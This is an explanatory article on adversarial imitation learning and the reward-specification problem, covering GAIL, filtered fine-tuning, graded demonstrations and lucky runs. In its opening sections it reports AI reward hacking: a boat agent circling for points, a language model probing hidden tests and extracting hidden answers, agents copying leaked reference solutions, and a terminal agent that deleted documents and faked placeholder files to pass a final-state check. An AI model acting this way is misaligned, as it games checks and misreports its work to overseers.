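# Learning control policies from successful examples instead of a written reward: adversarial imitation and the reward-specification problem

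## Why a reward is hard to write, and what can replace it

Adversarial imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train a controller from examples of good behaviour. The controller may steer a robot, drive a simulated car or set the valves of a gas plant. Most other trial-and-error methods need a reward, a numerical score for each action, and a person has to write the formula for it. Adversarial imitation replaces the formula with a second model, the discriminator, which learns to tell the controller's behaviour from the examples. The controller improves by making its behaviour harder for the discriminator to tell from the examples.

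### The control problem

The methods belong to reinforcement learning. The program that acts is called the agent, and everything it acts on is the environment. At each step, the agent receives the state of the environment (in a plant, sensor readings such as temperature and pressure) and takes an action, such as closing a valve. The environment then moves to a new state. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one complete run.

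A reward is a number for one step. The return is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory, with later rewards discounted:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and the closer γ is to 1, the more weight later rewards get. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) gives the example of an agent that earns a reward of 1 at every step forever. With γ = 0.9, its return is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

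Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The agent tries actions and receives rewards and new states from the environment, and the learning algorithm makes the actions that preceded high returns more probable. The designer states the goal only through the reward. Santana suggests that in a maze, a designer might subtract 1 point per step to encourage short routes, or give 100 points for reaching the goal and deduct 10 for hitting an obstacle. If the designer combines these rewards, a collision becomes worthwhile whenever it saves more than ten steps, which the designer may not notice.

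### Rewards that come too late and rewards that miss the goal

The environment determines the states, the actions and the laws by which one state follows another, but it does not come with a reward. In their survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) stress that the designer has to craft the reward, often from only a verbal description of the goal. Roy (2024), in the doctoral thesis *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calls providing an agent with a reward function reward specification. Roy adds that many researchers have never had to do this, because they report results on established benchmarks that come with a reward. In a real application, reward specification can decide whether the project works at all.

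The reward-specification problem takes two forms. In some tasks, the result is known only at the end, so nobody can write a reward for each step. In others, a per-step reward is easy to write but rewards the wrong behavior.

In industrial plants, results come late. *PAIL* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2024), which describes an adversarial imitation system for such plants, uses records of 1,100 production runs from the gas industry. Each run has 30 steps, and the record of each step holds 51 readings and the values of five types of action. The whole run gets a single score at the end, which combines economic efficiency with carbon credits. An action's worth depends on what came before it, since shutting a gas valve affects the next operation on the same equipment. An engineer cannot easily tell from the final score what the valve setting at step 12 contributed.

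A designer could still give zero reward for 29 steps and the whole score at the last one. That is a valid reward, but it gives the learning algorithm only one number for judging 150 settings. Tang and colleagues tried a sparse reward with DQN, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and found it of limited use. DQN in its usual form suits small sets of discrete actions, but the plant's actions are continuous, so the comparison may slightly understate how useful sparse rewards are in general.

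The boat race CoastRunners is the standard example of a reward that misses the goal. Most players understand the aim as finishing quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on these points, on the assumption that they would reflect the aim. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Mis-specification is this gap between the target that training optimises and the one its designers intended.

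DeepMind (2020) traces the boat's behaviour to reward shaping, which means rewarding the agent for intermediate steps because a reward given only at the finish is hard to learn from. So the usual remedy for a late reward can end up rewarding the wrong thing. Shaping is safe when it is potential-based, meaning that the designer assigns a value to each state and rewards only the change in value from one state to the next. Discounting aside, these rewards sum to zero over a full circle, so the boat would have gained nothing by circling in the lagoon.

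Writing the formula more carefully helps, though it may not remove the risk. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming*, a theoretical paper from 2022, defines a written reward as unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected return under it while lowering the expected return under the true reward. According to the paper, this condition is so strong because expected return is linear in how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose their actions partly at random, two rewards can meet the condition only if one of them is constant or, trivially, if both rank every policy identically. For finite sets of policies, however, non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist. The theorem also doesn't show that training will find the harmful policies, only that they exist.

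Training finds such loopholes outside old video games too. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, ran OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks and found it trying to exploit the scoring. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, and on that basis it estimated that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human about 11.3 hours. Counting the attempts as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. METR considers neither figure a robust measurement.

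METR tested a finished model, but *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents on a mixture of tasks, reports similar behaviour during training, where it earns reward. The models copied reference solutions that the developers had left exposed in places such as build folders and package caches. In one early run, this happened in 12.33% of all trajectories on one group of coding tasks, and in 42.84% of the trajectories with a positive reward. This is usually called reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward by means that do not achieve the goal. The developers removed the leaks they had found and protected the test files. The same problem can also affect methods that replace a reward with examples of success. If someone had collected the rewarded trajectories on those tasks as examples to imitate, more than two in five would have shown copying.

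### What can stand in for a reward

People can often recognise a good result even when they could not have scored each step towards it, and the substitutes for a written reward rely on this. Yu and colleagues list demonstrations, goal states and preferences between pieces of behaviour, and consider all of them much easier to ask a human expert for than a reward function. An operator with an archive of past runs can also rank them by final result. Adversarial imitation can use expert demonstrations, ranked trajectories or examples of successful end states, and a person has to judge something different in each case.

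To provide demonstrations, an expert performs the task, perhaps by steering a robot with a joystick, while a computer records the states and actions. OpenAI proposed this for the boat, reasoning that the vast majority of humans would try to complete the course. Someone has to judge whether the expert is good enough and whether the recorded habits are worth copying. Santana notes that demonstrators commonly overshoot turns, hesitate and move jerkily, and a perfect imitation reproduces all of it. One should also not normally expect an imitator to outperform its expert. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) calls this a common point of confusion, since the method aims to replicate behaviour and only some variants add ways to improve on it.

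Ranking past trajectories requires no expert, and it can handle a result that comes late. Tang and colleagues keep the top 10% of runs by outcome score, 110 of the 1,100 gas runs, as the high-performing set for the agent to imitate. Someone still has to choose the cutoff and write the formula for the outcome score, including how much carbon offsets how much profit. That formula can be as wrong as any reward per step. If an archive of CoastRunners games included those with the boat circling in the lagoon, and someone ranked the archive by points, those games would come out on top.

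Examples of successful end states require the least recording. Somebody collects snapshots of the finished job, such as a block in its slot, and the agent must reach a similar state by any route. The person choosing the snapshots has to judge whether they show everything that matters, which is hard. *Tmax* (2026), a paper on agents that work in a computer terminal, describes an agent assigned to extract invoice data from a set of documents. The agent accidentally deleted the documents, reasoned that the evaluation "likely checks the final state", then created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the invoice table by hand. The run scored 0, but a check that looked only for the right file names and a plausible table might well have passed it.

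### Copying the examples step by step

The simplest way to use demonstrations is behaviour cloning. It splits them into state-action pairs and trains the policy by supervised learning to predict the expert's action from the state. For discrete actions, the loss on one pair is −ln π(a|s), which is small when the policy gives the expert's action a high probability. For continuous actions, such as a valve setting, the usual loss is the squared distance between the policy's action and the expert's. The method doesn't need a reward, a simulator or trial and error.

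Its weakness appears when the policy runs on its own. The training data cover the states that the expert visited. A small mistake takes the agent slightly off that path, where there are fewer examples and the next mistake is more likely. Santana attributes this to covariate shift, a mismatch between the policy's trajectories and those the expert would produce, and calls the result compounding error.

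A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a cloned policy chooses wrongly with probability 0.02 at each step while it is on familiar ground, and that a run has 30 steps, as in the gas data. If no mistake affected what came after it, the expected number of wrong steps would be 30 × 0.02 = 0.6. Now take the opposite extreme, in which the policy never recovers from its first mistake and every later action is wrong as well. The probability that step t is wrong is then 1 − 0.98ᵗ, and the expected number of wrong steps is the sum over the run:

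(1 − 0.98¹) + (1 − 0.98²) + … + (1 − 0.98³⁰) ≈ 7.7

That is about thirteen times as many at the same 2% error rate. Doubling the length of the run doubles the figure for harmless mistakes to 1.2 and raises the figure for unrecoverable ones to about 25.6. When mistakes are rare over the whole run, the figure for unrecoverable ones grows roughly with the square of the run's length. Real controllers fall between these extremes, because a slightly wrong setting often does no lasting damage.

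Tang and colleagues tested behaviour cloning as a baseline, and it did badly on every measure, on both the gas data and a second data set from a supply chain. They blame compounding errors and the method's heavy reliance on high-quality expert data. That is plausible, but they ran no experiment to separate the two causes. The method had 110 good gas runs to copy, so a shortage of examples could explain much of its poor performance there.

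DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) is a known fix. The learner runs its own policy, an expert gives the right action for each state it reached, and the learner adds these pairs to its training set. The policy then has examples for the states its own mistakes lead to. But DAgger needs an available expert, and an archive of production runs doesn't contain the right action for a state that none of those runs reached. Adversarial imitation doesn't need this expert, because the agent acts for itself, usually in a simulator, and the discriminator scores how closely its behaviour matches the examples.

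Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function under which the expert's behaviour would be optimal. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can then optimise that reward, possibly under new conditions in which a copied sequence of actions would fail. But many rewards fit the same behaviour, and a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since it makes every policy equally good. Yu and colleagues therefore call the problem ill-posed. They describe a common remedy, the maximum-entropy approach, which assumes that the expert produces a trajectory τ with probability proportional to exp(R(τ)), where R(τ) is the total reward along it, and looks for the reward that makes the recorded trajectories most probable. Zero everywhere is then usually a poor answer, because it makes the expert's trajectories no more probable than any others. Fitting the reward requires comparing the recorded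 trajectories with all those that could have occurred, which takes a lot of computation in large problems. Adversarial training offers a way to make this comparison with a discriminator.

### The order of training

A system that learns from successful runs in this adversarial way, with a performance estimator added as in PAIL, goes through four steps.

1. The designers select the examples, for instance the best tenth of the recorded runs.
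2. The discriminator trains on samples from these examples and samples from the agent's own behaviour. Its output D is the probability that a sample comes from the high-performing set.
3. The learning algorithm updates the policy so that the agent's behaviour receives higher values of D.
4. The performance estimator, a further learned model, predicts how much each of the agent's actions contributes to the outcome score, and the next policy update uses these predictions together with D.

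Selection happens once, before training begins. The other steps repeat, and the discriminator has to train again each time on fresh behaviour because the policy it learned to recognise has changed.

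## Choosing which trajectories count as successful

Picking the best tenth of an archive still amounts to writing a reward, with 1 for each selected run and 0 for the rest. Under plain imitation, the agent learns nothing else about the goal, so designers now exercise their judgement by choosing examples. The simplest way to choose is a fixed cut by outcome score, like PAIL's top 10%. Designers can also ask people to grade the examples, let the training algorithm weight them, use bad runs to show the agent what to avoid, or have the agent collect its own best runs.

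### What imitating a filtered set does

Suppose that a single policy, π_old, produced every run in the archive. (If several operators did, π_old is their blend.) Behaviour cloning on the whole archive would simply recover π_old. Cloning the selected runs alone gives a different policy, which follows from Bayes' rule:

π(a|s, success) = π_old(a|s) · P(success|s, a) / P(success|s)

"Success" here means that the run is in the selected set. P(success|s, a) is the chance of success after taking action a in state s, with π_old choosing all later actions. P(success|s) is the average of these chances over the actions that π_old takes in s, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1. Imitation therefore shifts the old policy towards the actions that more often led to success.

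*Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) uses an example with two levers. The left lever succeeds half the time and the right lever always succeeds. If the old policy pulls each equally often, a quarter of all runs are successes on the left and half are successes on the right. A policy that imitates only the successful runs therefore pulls right two thirds of the time. Its success rate is 1/3 × 0.5 + 2/3 × 1 ≈ 83%, up from 75% for the old policy but below the 100% it would get by always pulling right.

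The same calculation works in any state. Write p(a) for P(success|s, a), and p̄ for its average under π_old. If the agent makes this one decision by the new policy and all later ones by the old, its chance of success is

Σ π_old(a|s) · p(a)² / p̄ = p̄ + Var(p) / p̄

A variance is never negative, so the new policy does at least as well as the old one. It does strictly better unless all the actions that π_old uses have the same chance of success. The policy improvement theorem extends this comparison from one decision to the whole run.

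The gain from one decision can be tiny. If operators used two valve settings equally often, and success followed one 9% of the time and the other 11%, an imitator trained on the successful runs picks the better setting 55% of the time. Its success rate rises from 10% to 10.1%. Thirty such decisions in a run might add about three percentage points.

All this assumes that the archive is large enough to estimate the probabilities and that the recorded state includes everything that affects success. The imitator also can't discover an action that π_old never took, because that action's probability stays at zero. Imitation raises the chance of landing in the selected set. If a score threshold defines that set, the imitator beats the threshold more often, but its average score can still fall.

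### Filtering as a form of reinforcement learning

Developers of language models use the same recipe under the name of supervised fine-tuning on curated data. They take a trained model, keep only good outputs, and train the model further to reproduce them. Qin and Springenberg argue that this already optimises a reinforcement-learning objective, if loosely. Their argument starts from the expected return J of a new policy, expressed through runs that the old policy recorded:

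J = E_old[ (p_new(τ) / p_old(τ)) · R(τ) ]

The ratio corrects for how much more or less often the new policy would produce the trajectory τ. Since x ≥ 1 + ln x for every positive x, it follows that

J ≥ E_old[ R(τ) · ln p_new(τ) ] + constant

Now let R be 1 for selected runs and 0 for the rest. The right-hand side becomes, up to a constant factor, the average log-probability of the selected runs, which supervised training maximises. Fine-tuning on the selected runs therefore raises a lower bound on the expected return when the filter defines the reward.

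The bound is exact only while the new policy equals the old one, and it loosens as they move apart. This is why the imitator in the lever example stops at choosing the right lever two thirds of the time, where the bound is highest, although the true return would keep rising beyond that point. One way to improve further is to have the imitator generate fresh runs and train on the successes. Each round doubles the odds in favour of the right lever, so they reach 32 to 1 after five rounds.

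A fixed archive doesn't allow new runs, so Qin and Springenberg propose importance weighting. They multiply each selected run's contribution by q(τ)/p_old(τ), where q is a slightly delayed copy of the policy in training. Runs that the policy has come to favour then count for more, and the bound tightens. But the weights can become extreme, because the ratio for a run is the product of the ratios for its steps. A ratio of 1.2 at each of 30 steps multiplies to about 237. Qin and Springenberg therefore clip or smooth the weights.

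They report that the weighted version beats ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) found a smaller benefit. The weighted version averaged 31.86 over five mathematics benchmarks, against 30.28 for ordinary fine-tuning, and for one model it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on one of the benchmarks. That paper promotes a rival method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which weights each example by the probability the model currently gives it.

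*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop in Dynamic Fine-Tuning. Examples to which the model already assigns high probability get more weight, which makes them more probable still. With 10,000 training examples, Dynamic Fine-Tuning did far better than plain fine-tuning on mathematics (27.77 against 16.73). On medical questions it scored 29.19, while the model scored 31.38 before any fine-tuning. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model raised the medical score to 42.03. So reweighting can improve on plain imitation of the filtered examples, but it needs a limit on how far the model moves from the original.

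Plain filtering also gives every selected run equal weight, so the best gas run counts no more than the 110th best. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes supervised training, in reinforcement learning terms, as using a baseline of zero, which gives every example the same, maximal advantage. Where scores exist, Qin and Springenberg suggest sampling runs in proportion to quality by counting a run once for each of several thresholds it passes. With thresholds at the top 10%, 5% and 1%, the best 11 gas runs would count three times each.

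Filtering seems to work best as a first stage. *Agent Q* (2024), a paper on web agents, notes that fine-tuning on filtered runs tends to fall short of standard reinforcement learning, particularly in reasoning. The system in *CUA-Master* (2026), which operates a computer, still relies on filtering. Its developers fine-tune a model on verified runs over several rounds, restarting each time from the same base model with a larger collection of runs. They then switch to reinforcement learning on task outcomes to improve the model beyond the point where fine-tuning plateaus.

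### Grading the examples instead of cutting

Selecting runs by a score cutoff requires a score, and the cutoff can be too strict or too loose. In the gas archive, keeping the top 1% would leave 11 runs, or 330 steps, to imitate. Keeping the top 50% would leave plenty of data but include runs barely better than the median. Grading the examples avoids having to choose a cutoff, because mediocre runs are kept at a reduced weight.

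Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, ask people for a confidence score r, the probability that a given state-action pair came from an optimal policy. They argue that these scores are easier to collect than good demonstrations, since a basketball fan can recognise good play without being able to produce it. Even professionals demonstrate the game imperfectly, with 14.3 turnovers per game.

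If α is the overall share of optimal behaviour in the data, the distribution of optimal behaviour follows from the data as a whole:

p_opt(s, a) = r(s, a) · p(s, a) / α

This is the filtered-policy formula with a person's judgement in place of the chance of success. With α = 1/3, a pair with confidence 0.9 gets a weight of 2.7, and a pair with confidence 0.1 gets 0.3.

Wu and colleagues assume that people will label only a small part of the data, and they offer two methods for using the rest. 2IWIL trains a classifier on the labelled part, predicts scores for everything else, and runs adversarial imitation on the weighted examples. IC-GAIL leaves the examples unweighted, mixes the agent's behaviour with non-optimal behaviour, and trains the agent until the mixture matches the data. If a third of the data is optimal, the mixture is one part agent behaviour to two parts non-optimal behaviour,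 so it can match the data only if the agent behaves like the optimal third. IC-GAIL avoids the classifier's errors but learns more slowly, because the agent's behaviour is only part of the mixture given to the discriminator.

Wu and colleagues tested their methods on simulated robots, using equal amounts of data from one optimal policy and two half-trained ones, with 20% of the data labelled. Both methods clearly beat adversarial imitation that ignored the labels, and IC-GAIL came close to the optimal policy on four tasks. The gain was smaller on Walker2d, a walking task. The labels came from a classifier trained on the demonstration data, not from a person. Both methods held up when Wu and colleagues added random noise to the scores, but random errors tend to average out. If a human grader consistently preferred smooth-looking movement to effective movement, the agent would learn that preference.

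Other methods do without graders. *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023) describes WGAIL as computing each example's weight during training from the discriminator's output and the action's probability under the current policy. WGAIL uses no outside information about quality, so the difference between good and bad examples must already show in the data. If most operators shared a bad habit, it's hard to see how such weights would expose it. *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (2021) evaluates the resulting policy with a separate measure, called the outer loss, and adjusts the weights to improve the result. The designers have to choose this measure, which brings back a small part of the problem of writing a reward.

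Ordinary adversarial imitation trains the discriminator to treat every example as good, including the poor ones that look just like the agent's own early behaviour. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) introduces UID-GAIL, which leaves the examples unlabelled, so each may be good or bad. It treats a fraction of them as matching the agent's behaviour, and only the rest count as evidence of what to imitate. The paper reports that UID-GAIL outperformed the comparison methods on two sets of simulated robot tasks. Methods of this type usually need an estimate of how much of the data is good, which somebody has to supply for real archives.

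### Using failures

Keeping only the top 10% of the archive discards every record of what went badly wrong. Adversarial cooperative imitation learning (ACIL), a method designed for choosing medical treatments, also learns from failures. Its records include patients who survived and patients who died. One discriminator compares the policy's treatments with those of the survivors, and the policy receives reward for resembling them. Another learns to recognise the trajectories of patients who died, and the policy receives reward for differing from them.

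An action that appears in most of the best runs may be a good one, or operators may simply use it all the time. Counting how often it appears in the bad runs distinguishes the two cases. But failures can also make a useful treatment look harmful. Doctors reserve some treatments for the sickest patients, many of whom die anyway. Unless the recorded state captures how ill each patient was, ACIL could learn to avoid those treatments.

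*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes another trade-off, in training language models. Training without failures keeps the policy close to the one that produced the data, which limits how much it can improve before someone has to collect new runs. Training against failures carelessly can wreck the model, because ln π can rise only to 0 for a good run but can fall without limit for a bad one, and the algorithm may keep lowering it at the expense of everything else.

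### The agent's own best runs

An agent without an archive can build one during training. *Generative Adversarial Self-Imitation Learning* (Guo, Oh and colleagues, 2018) introduces GASIL, which keeps a buffer of the K highest-return runs the agent has produced so far. In each iteration, the agent runs its current policy and adds any new run that ranks in the top K. The buffer serves as the high-performing set for adversarial imitation. As the agent improves, better runs replace older ones, so selection continues throughout training.

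This still requires a return to rank the runs by, but the return can arrive late because the discriminator gives a signal at every step. Guo and colleagues tested this on simulated robots by withholding rewards and giving the agent the accumulated total every 20 steps. Adding GASIL to PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, improved results on all tasks by a large margin, and by more than it did with immediate rewards. It also beat PPO combined with behaviour cloning of the same top runs on most of the ordinary tasks. The agent received the environment's reward as well as the discriminator's, so these experiments show that self-imitation is a useful supplement but are weaker evidence of how well it would work alone.

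Results on a simpler task suggest why GASIL helps. The agent is a point that moves around a plane, gaining 10 for each green object it collects and 5 for each blue one, and losing 5 for each orange one. Moving fast also reduces its reward. PPO alone soon settled on a route to a single green object. With GASIL, it learned more slowly at first but ended up collecting two. Guo and colleagues conjecture that the penalties near the green objects discouraged PPO from exploring further. The discriminator's reward depends only on similarity to the best runs, which had picked up some orange objects while passing through that area.

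Buffer size matters for the same reason as the cutoff in an archive. On Walker2d, buffers of 500 and 5,000 steps both gave poor results, because the smaller held too few examples and the larger included runs with lower returns.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that methods like theirs can guarantee improvement only in a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. When they added random noise to the agent's observations on Walker2d, GASIL's advantage over PPO grew. But this noise mainly makes the state harder to observe, so it does little to test what happens when a bad decision leads to a high return by chance.

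### When the best runs were lucky

Suppose an archive holds 1,000 past runs, each with a single decision. In 500 of them the operator chose gamble A, which scores 100 points with probability 0.1 and −50 otherwise, for a mean of 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50 = −35. In the other 500 the operator chose B, which always scores 20. About 50 of the A runs score 100, and these are the top 5% of the archive. An agent that imitates only these runs always chooses A and scores −35 on average, compared with −7.5 for the whole archive and 20 for always choosing B.

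The filtered-policy formula still holds. Success here means scoring 100, and imitation raises the chance of that from 5% to 10% by choosing the action with the worse average score.

A looser cut does better in this case. The table assumes exactly 50 wins and breaks ties among the B runs at random.

| Runs selected | A runs | B runs | Mean score of the imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 50 | 0 | −35 |
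| Top 10% | 50 | 50 | −7.5 |
| Top 20% | 50 | 150 | 6.25 |
| Top 55% | 50 | 500 | 15 |
| All | 500 | 500 | −7.5 |

Even with the best of these cuts, the imitator still chooses A one time in eleven. A larger archive wouldn't help, because the proportions would stay the same. Giving extra weight to the highest scores would make the error worse, and a buffer of the agent's best runs so far would fill up with gambles that paid off. The discriminator doesn't correct the error either, because if all the examples show A, it scores A as successful.

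How much this matters depends on how much of the score is luck. In the gas archive, a run might reach the top tenth because of good valve settings or favourable conditions. If the recorded readings capture those conditions, the agent can learn which settings suit them. Otherwise, selecting by score favours runs with good conditions, and the agent copies whatever settings the operators happened to use.

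Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, study the same problem in Decision Transformer, a model that learns to predict which action preceded a given return. At run time, the user specifies a high return and the model predicts the action. In one example, a safe action always earns 1, while a gamble sometimes earns 1 but loses 2.5 on average. When the user specifies a return of 1, the model gambles a third of the time, so its mean return is −0.17.

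Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a policy trained in this way and asked for an outcome reliably reaches it if and only if knowing the outcome doesn't change the probabilities of what the environment does after each action. Gamble A fails this condition because it wins one time in ten in the archive but every time in the selected runs. An agent that imitates those runs therefore acts as if A always wins.

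The natural remedy is to judge actions by their average result. This is easy in the example, where the A runs average −35 and the B runs average 20. But with 30 steps and continuous valve settings, no two runs are alike, so averaging requires a rule for which runs count as the same behaviour.

Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, learns this grouping. One model assigns each trajectory to a cluster, and a second is trained to predict the environment's next state from the cluster label and the past states and actions. The clustering model is trained to make its label useless for this prediction, which stops it from grouping trajectories by luck. It is also trained to make the label useful for predicting the agent's actions, since otherwise it could put every trajectory in the same cluster. ESPER then computes each cluster's average return, and the policy learns which actions go with which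 average.

The paper compares ESPER with Decision Transformer on three tasks where the best possible mean score is 1. On a gambling task, Decision Transformer averaged −0.02 and ESPER 1.0. On a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, Decision Transformer scored 0.57 and ESPER 0.81. On the board game Connect Four, ESPER scored 0.99. The paper gives conflicting Decision Transformer scores for that game, 0.8 in its results table and at most 0.2 in the text, but both are lower than ESPER's. Conservative Q-learning, an established method that estimates the expected return of each action directly, scored only 0.61 on Connect Four and 0.7 on 2048. It also scored 1.0 on the gambling task, however, so an ordinary value estimate is enough for a problem as simple as A and B.

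ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of how the environment responds, and Paster and colleagues warn that the clustering may fail without one. Its adversarial training is sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and the same data can be clustered in many ways, some of which give better policies than others. Its experiments used 100,000 steps of data for the gamble, a million for Connect Four and five million for 2048, whereas the whole gas archive has 33,000. Paster and colleagues used the cluster averages to steer a policy and did not try using them to select examples for adversarial imitation. One could rank runs by cluster average instead of raw score, but the gas archive has so few runs that the clusters might be too small for their averages to mean much.

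## How a discriminator turns examples into a training signal

Once designers have chosen the examples, the agent still needs a signal at every step. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) gets this signal from a discriminator that scores individual state-action pairs. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) derived the method from inverse reinforcement learning. They objected that the older method often solves a whole reinforcement-learning problem each time it updates its reward estimate, and that it returns only a reward, which doesn't tell the agent how to act.

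When the examples come from an archive, the expert is the blend of operators behind the selected runs.

### How often a policy visits each state and action

GAIL compares policies through their occupancy measures. The occupancy measure of a policy is the expected number of times it takes action a in state s, where a visit at step t counts only γᵗ:

ρ_π(s, a) = π(a|s) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π)

Every step adds one visit, so in an endless run the values sum to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Multiplying them by 1 − γ gives the normalised occupancy measure d_π, whose values sum to 1 like probabilities. If r(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, the expected return J is

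J(π) = Σ ρ_π(s, a) · r(s, a) = (1/(1 − γ)) · Σ d_π(s, a) · r(s, a)

Policies and occupancy measures correspond one to one, except that the measure leaves open what a policy would do in states it never reaches, which does not affect the return. Dividing the measure's value for each action by the total for its state recovers the policy. For example, if the measure gives 3 visits to opening a valve in some state and 1 to closing it, the policy opens the valve there 75% of the time. An agent that matches the expert's occupancy measure therefore acts as the expert does in every state the expert visits.

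A table of frequencies is an occupancy measure only if the visits to each state equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted visits that arrive from the step before. Runs selected by result can break this rule. For instance, no policy can reproduce the selected runs of gamble A, because they all end in a win. The agent can then match the examples only as closely as the environment allows.

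### From inverse reinforcement learning to a classifier

Ho and Ermon start from the maximum-entropy form of inverse reinforcement learning. They write it with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. In terms of rewards, it looks for the r that maximises

E_expert[r] − max_π ( E_π[r] + H(π) ) − ψ(r)

E_expert[r] and E_π[r] are the expected returns of the expert and of a policy π under the reward r. H(π) is the entropy of the policy, which increases as its choices become more random. The regulariser ψ(r) penalises rewards the designer considers implausible.

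The central result describes the policy that an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm would find if someone ran it on this inferred reward. It is the policy that minimises

max_r [ Σ (ρ_expert(s, a) − ρ_π(s, a)) · r(s, a) − ψ(r) ] − H(π)

The proof swaps the order of the searches over rewards and policies, which is valid because occupancy measures form a convex set. The choice of ψ determines how the first term measures the gap between the two occupancy measures.

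Without any penalty, if the agent visits some state-action pair less often than the expert, a large enough reward on that pair makes the term arbitrarily large. A large negative reward does the same for a pair the agent visits too often. The term stays bounded only if the policy has exactly the expert's occupancy measure. Inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning therefore amounts to matching occupancy measures, and the reward is only a means of enforcing the match.

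Exact matching doesn't work with limited data. The selected gas runs contain only 3,300 steps, so almost every possible pair of readings and valve settings has a frequency of zero. An agent that matched these frequencies exactly could never visit any of those pairs.

Earlier methods allowed only rewards that are weighted sums of a few hand-picked features, such as average temperature or speed, so the agent has to match only the expert's feature averages. This scales to large problems, but if the features leave out something that matters, the agent can match every average and still behave quite differently from the expert.

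GAIL allows any positive reward. Its penalty is the average over the expert's state-action pairs of r − ln(1 − e⁻ʳ), which becomes very large if r is near zero on those pairs. This looks arbitrary until one writes the reward as r = −ln(1 − D), where D lies between 0 and 1. The penalty for a pair is then −ln(1 − D) − ln D. Inserting both into the first term above cancels everything except

max_D Σ [ ρ_expert(s, a) · ln D(s, a) + ρ_π(s, a) · ln(1 − D(s, a)) ]

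This is the standard objective for training a classifier to estimate the probability that a pair came from the expert. Ho and Ermon reverse the labels, so in their formulas D is high for the agent's pairs.

### The training loop

The complete problem is a game in which the discriminator maximises a quantity and the policy minimises it:

min_π max_D E_expert[ln D(s, a)] + E_π[ln(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

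The weight λ sets how strongly the objective favors randomness in the policy's choices, and Ho and Ermon used λ = 0 on all but one of their tasks. Without the term that λ multiplies, the objective is the same as that of generative adversarial networks, which *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced for generating data such as images. That paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

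In image generation, the discriminator's gradient can be followed back through the image to adjust the generator's parameters. GAIL can't do this for a control policy because the policy's actions pass through an environment whose equations the algorithm doesn't know, so it uses the discriminator's output as a reward.

1. The agent runs its current policy and records the trajectories.
2. The discriminator takes a gradient step that raises D on the expert's pairs and lowers it on the agent's.
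3. Each recorded step receives the reward −ln(1 − D(s, a)), computed with the updated discriminator.
4. For each action, the algorithm adds up the discounted rewards from that step onwards. It then makes actions with high totals more probable, using trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far one update can move the policy.

Later methods turn D into a reward by other formulas, and the choice affects both what the agent learns and how stable training is.

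The totals in the last step are the main difference from behaviour cloning, which scores each action on its own, because they let GAIL take into account the states an action leads to. If a mistake takes the agent into unfamiliar states, actions that lead back towards the expert's states earn more reward than actions that lead further away, even though the examples don't show how to recover.

### What the best discriminator computes

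For a fixed policy, one can work out the best discriminator pair by pair. With d_E for the expert's normalised frequency of a pair and d_π for the agent's, the pair contributes d_E · ln D + d_π · ln(1 − D) to the objective. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives d_E/D = d_π/(1 − D), and so

D* = d_E / (d_E + d_π)

Goodfellow and colleagues proved, for data in general, that the optimal discriminator is D* = d_E/(d_E + d_π). Here d_E and d_π are the frequencies of a state-action pair in the expert's examples and in the agent's behavior. The proof assumes that the discriminator trains on equal numbers of samples from both and can output any value for any pair. The logarithm of D*/(1 − D*) is then ln(d_E/d_π), which is positive for pairs the agent produces less often than the expert and negative for pairs it produces more often.

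Suppose there is one state with two actions, A and B. The expert takes A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the untrained agent takes each action half the time. For A, D* = 0.8/1.3 ≈ 0.615, and for B, D* = 0.2/0.7 ≈ 0.286. The log-ratios are 0.47 for A and −0.92 for B, so the agent gets more reward from A and shifts towards it. The table shows the best discriminator's output as the agent changes.

| Agent's frequency of A and B | D* for A | D* for B | Log-ratio for A | Log-ratio for B |
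|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.615 | 0.286 | 0.47 | −0.92 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.533 | 0.400 | 0.13 | −0.41 |
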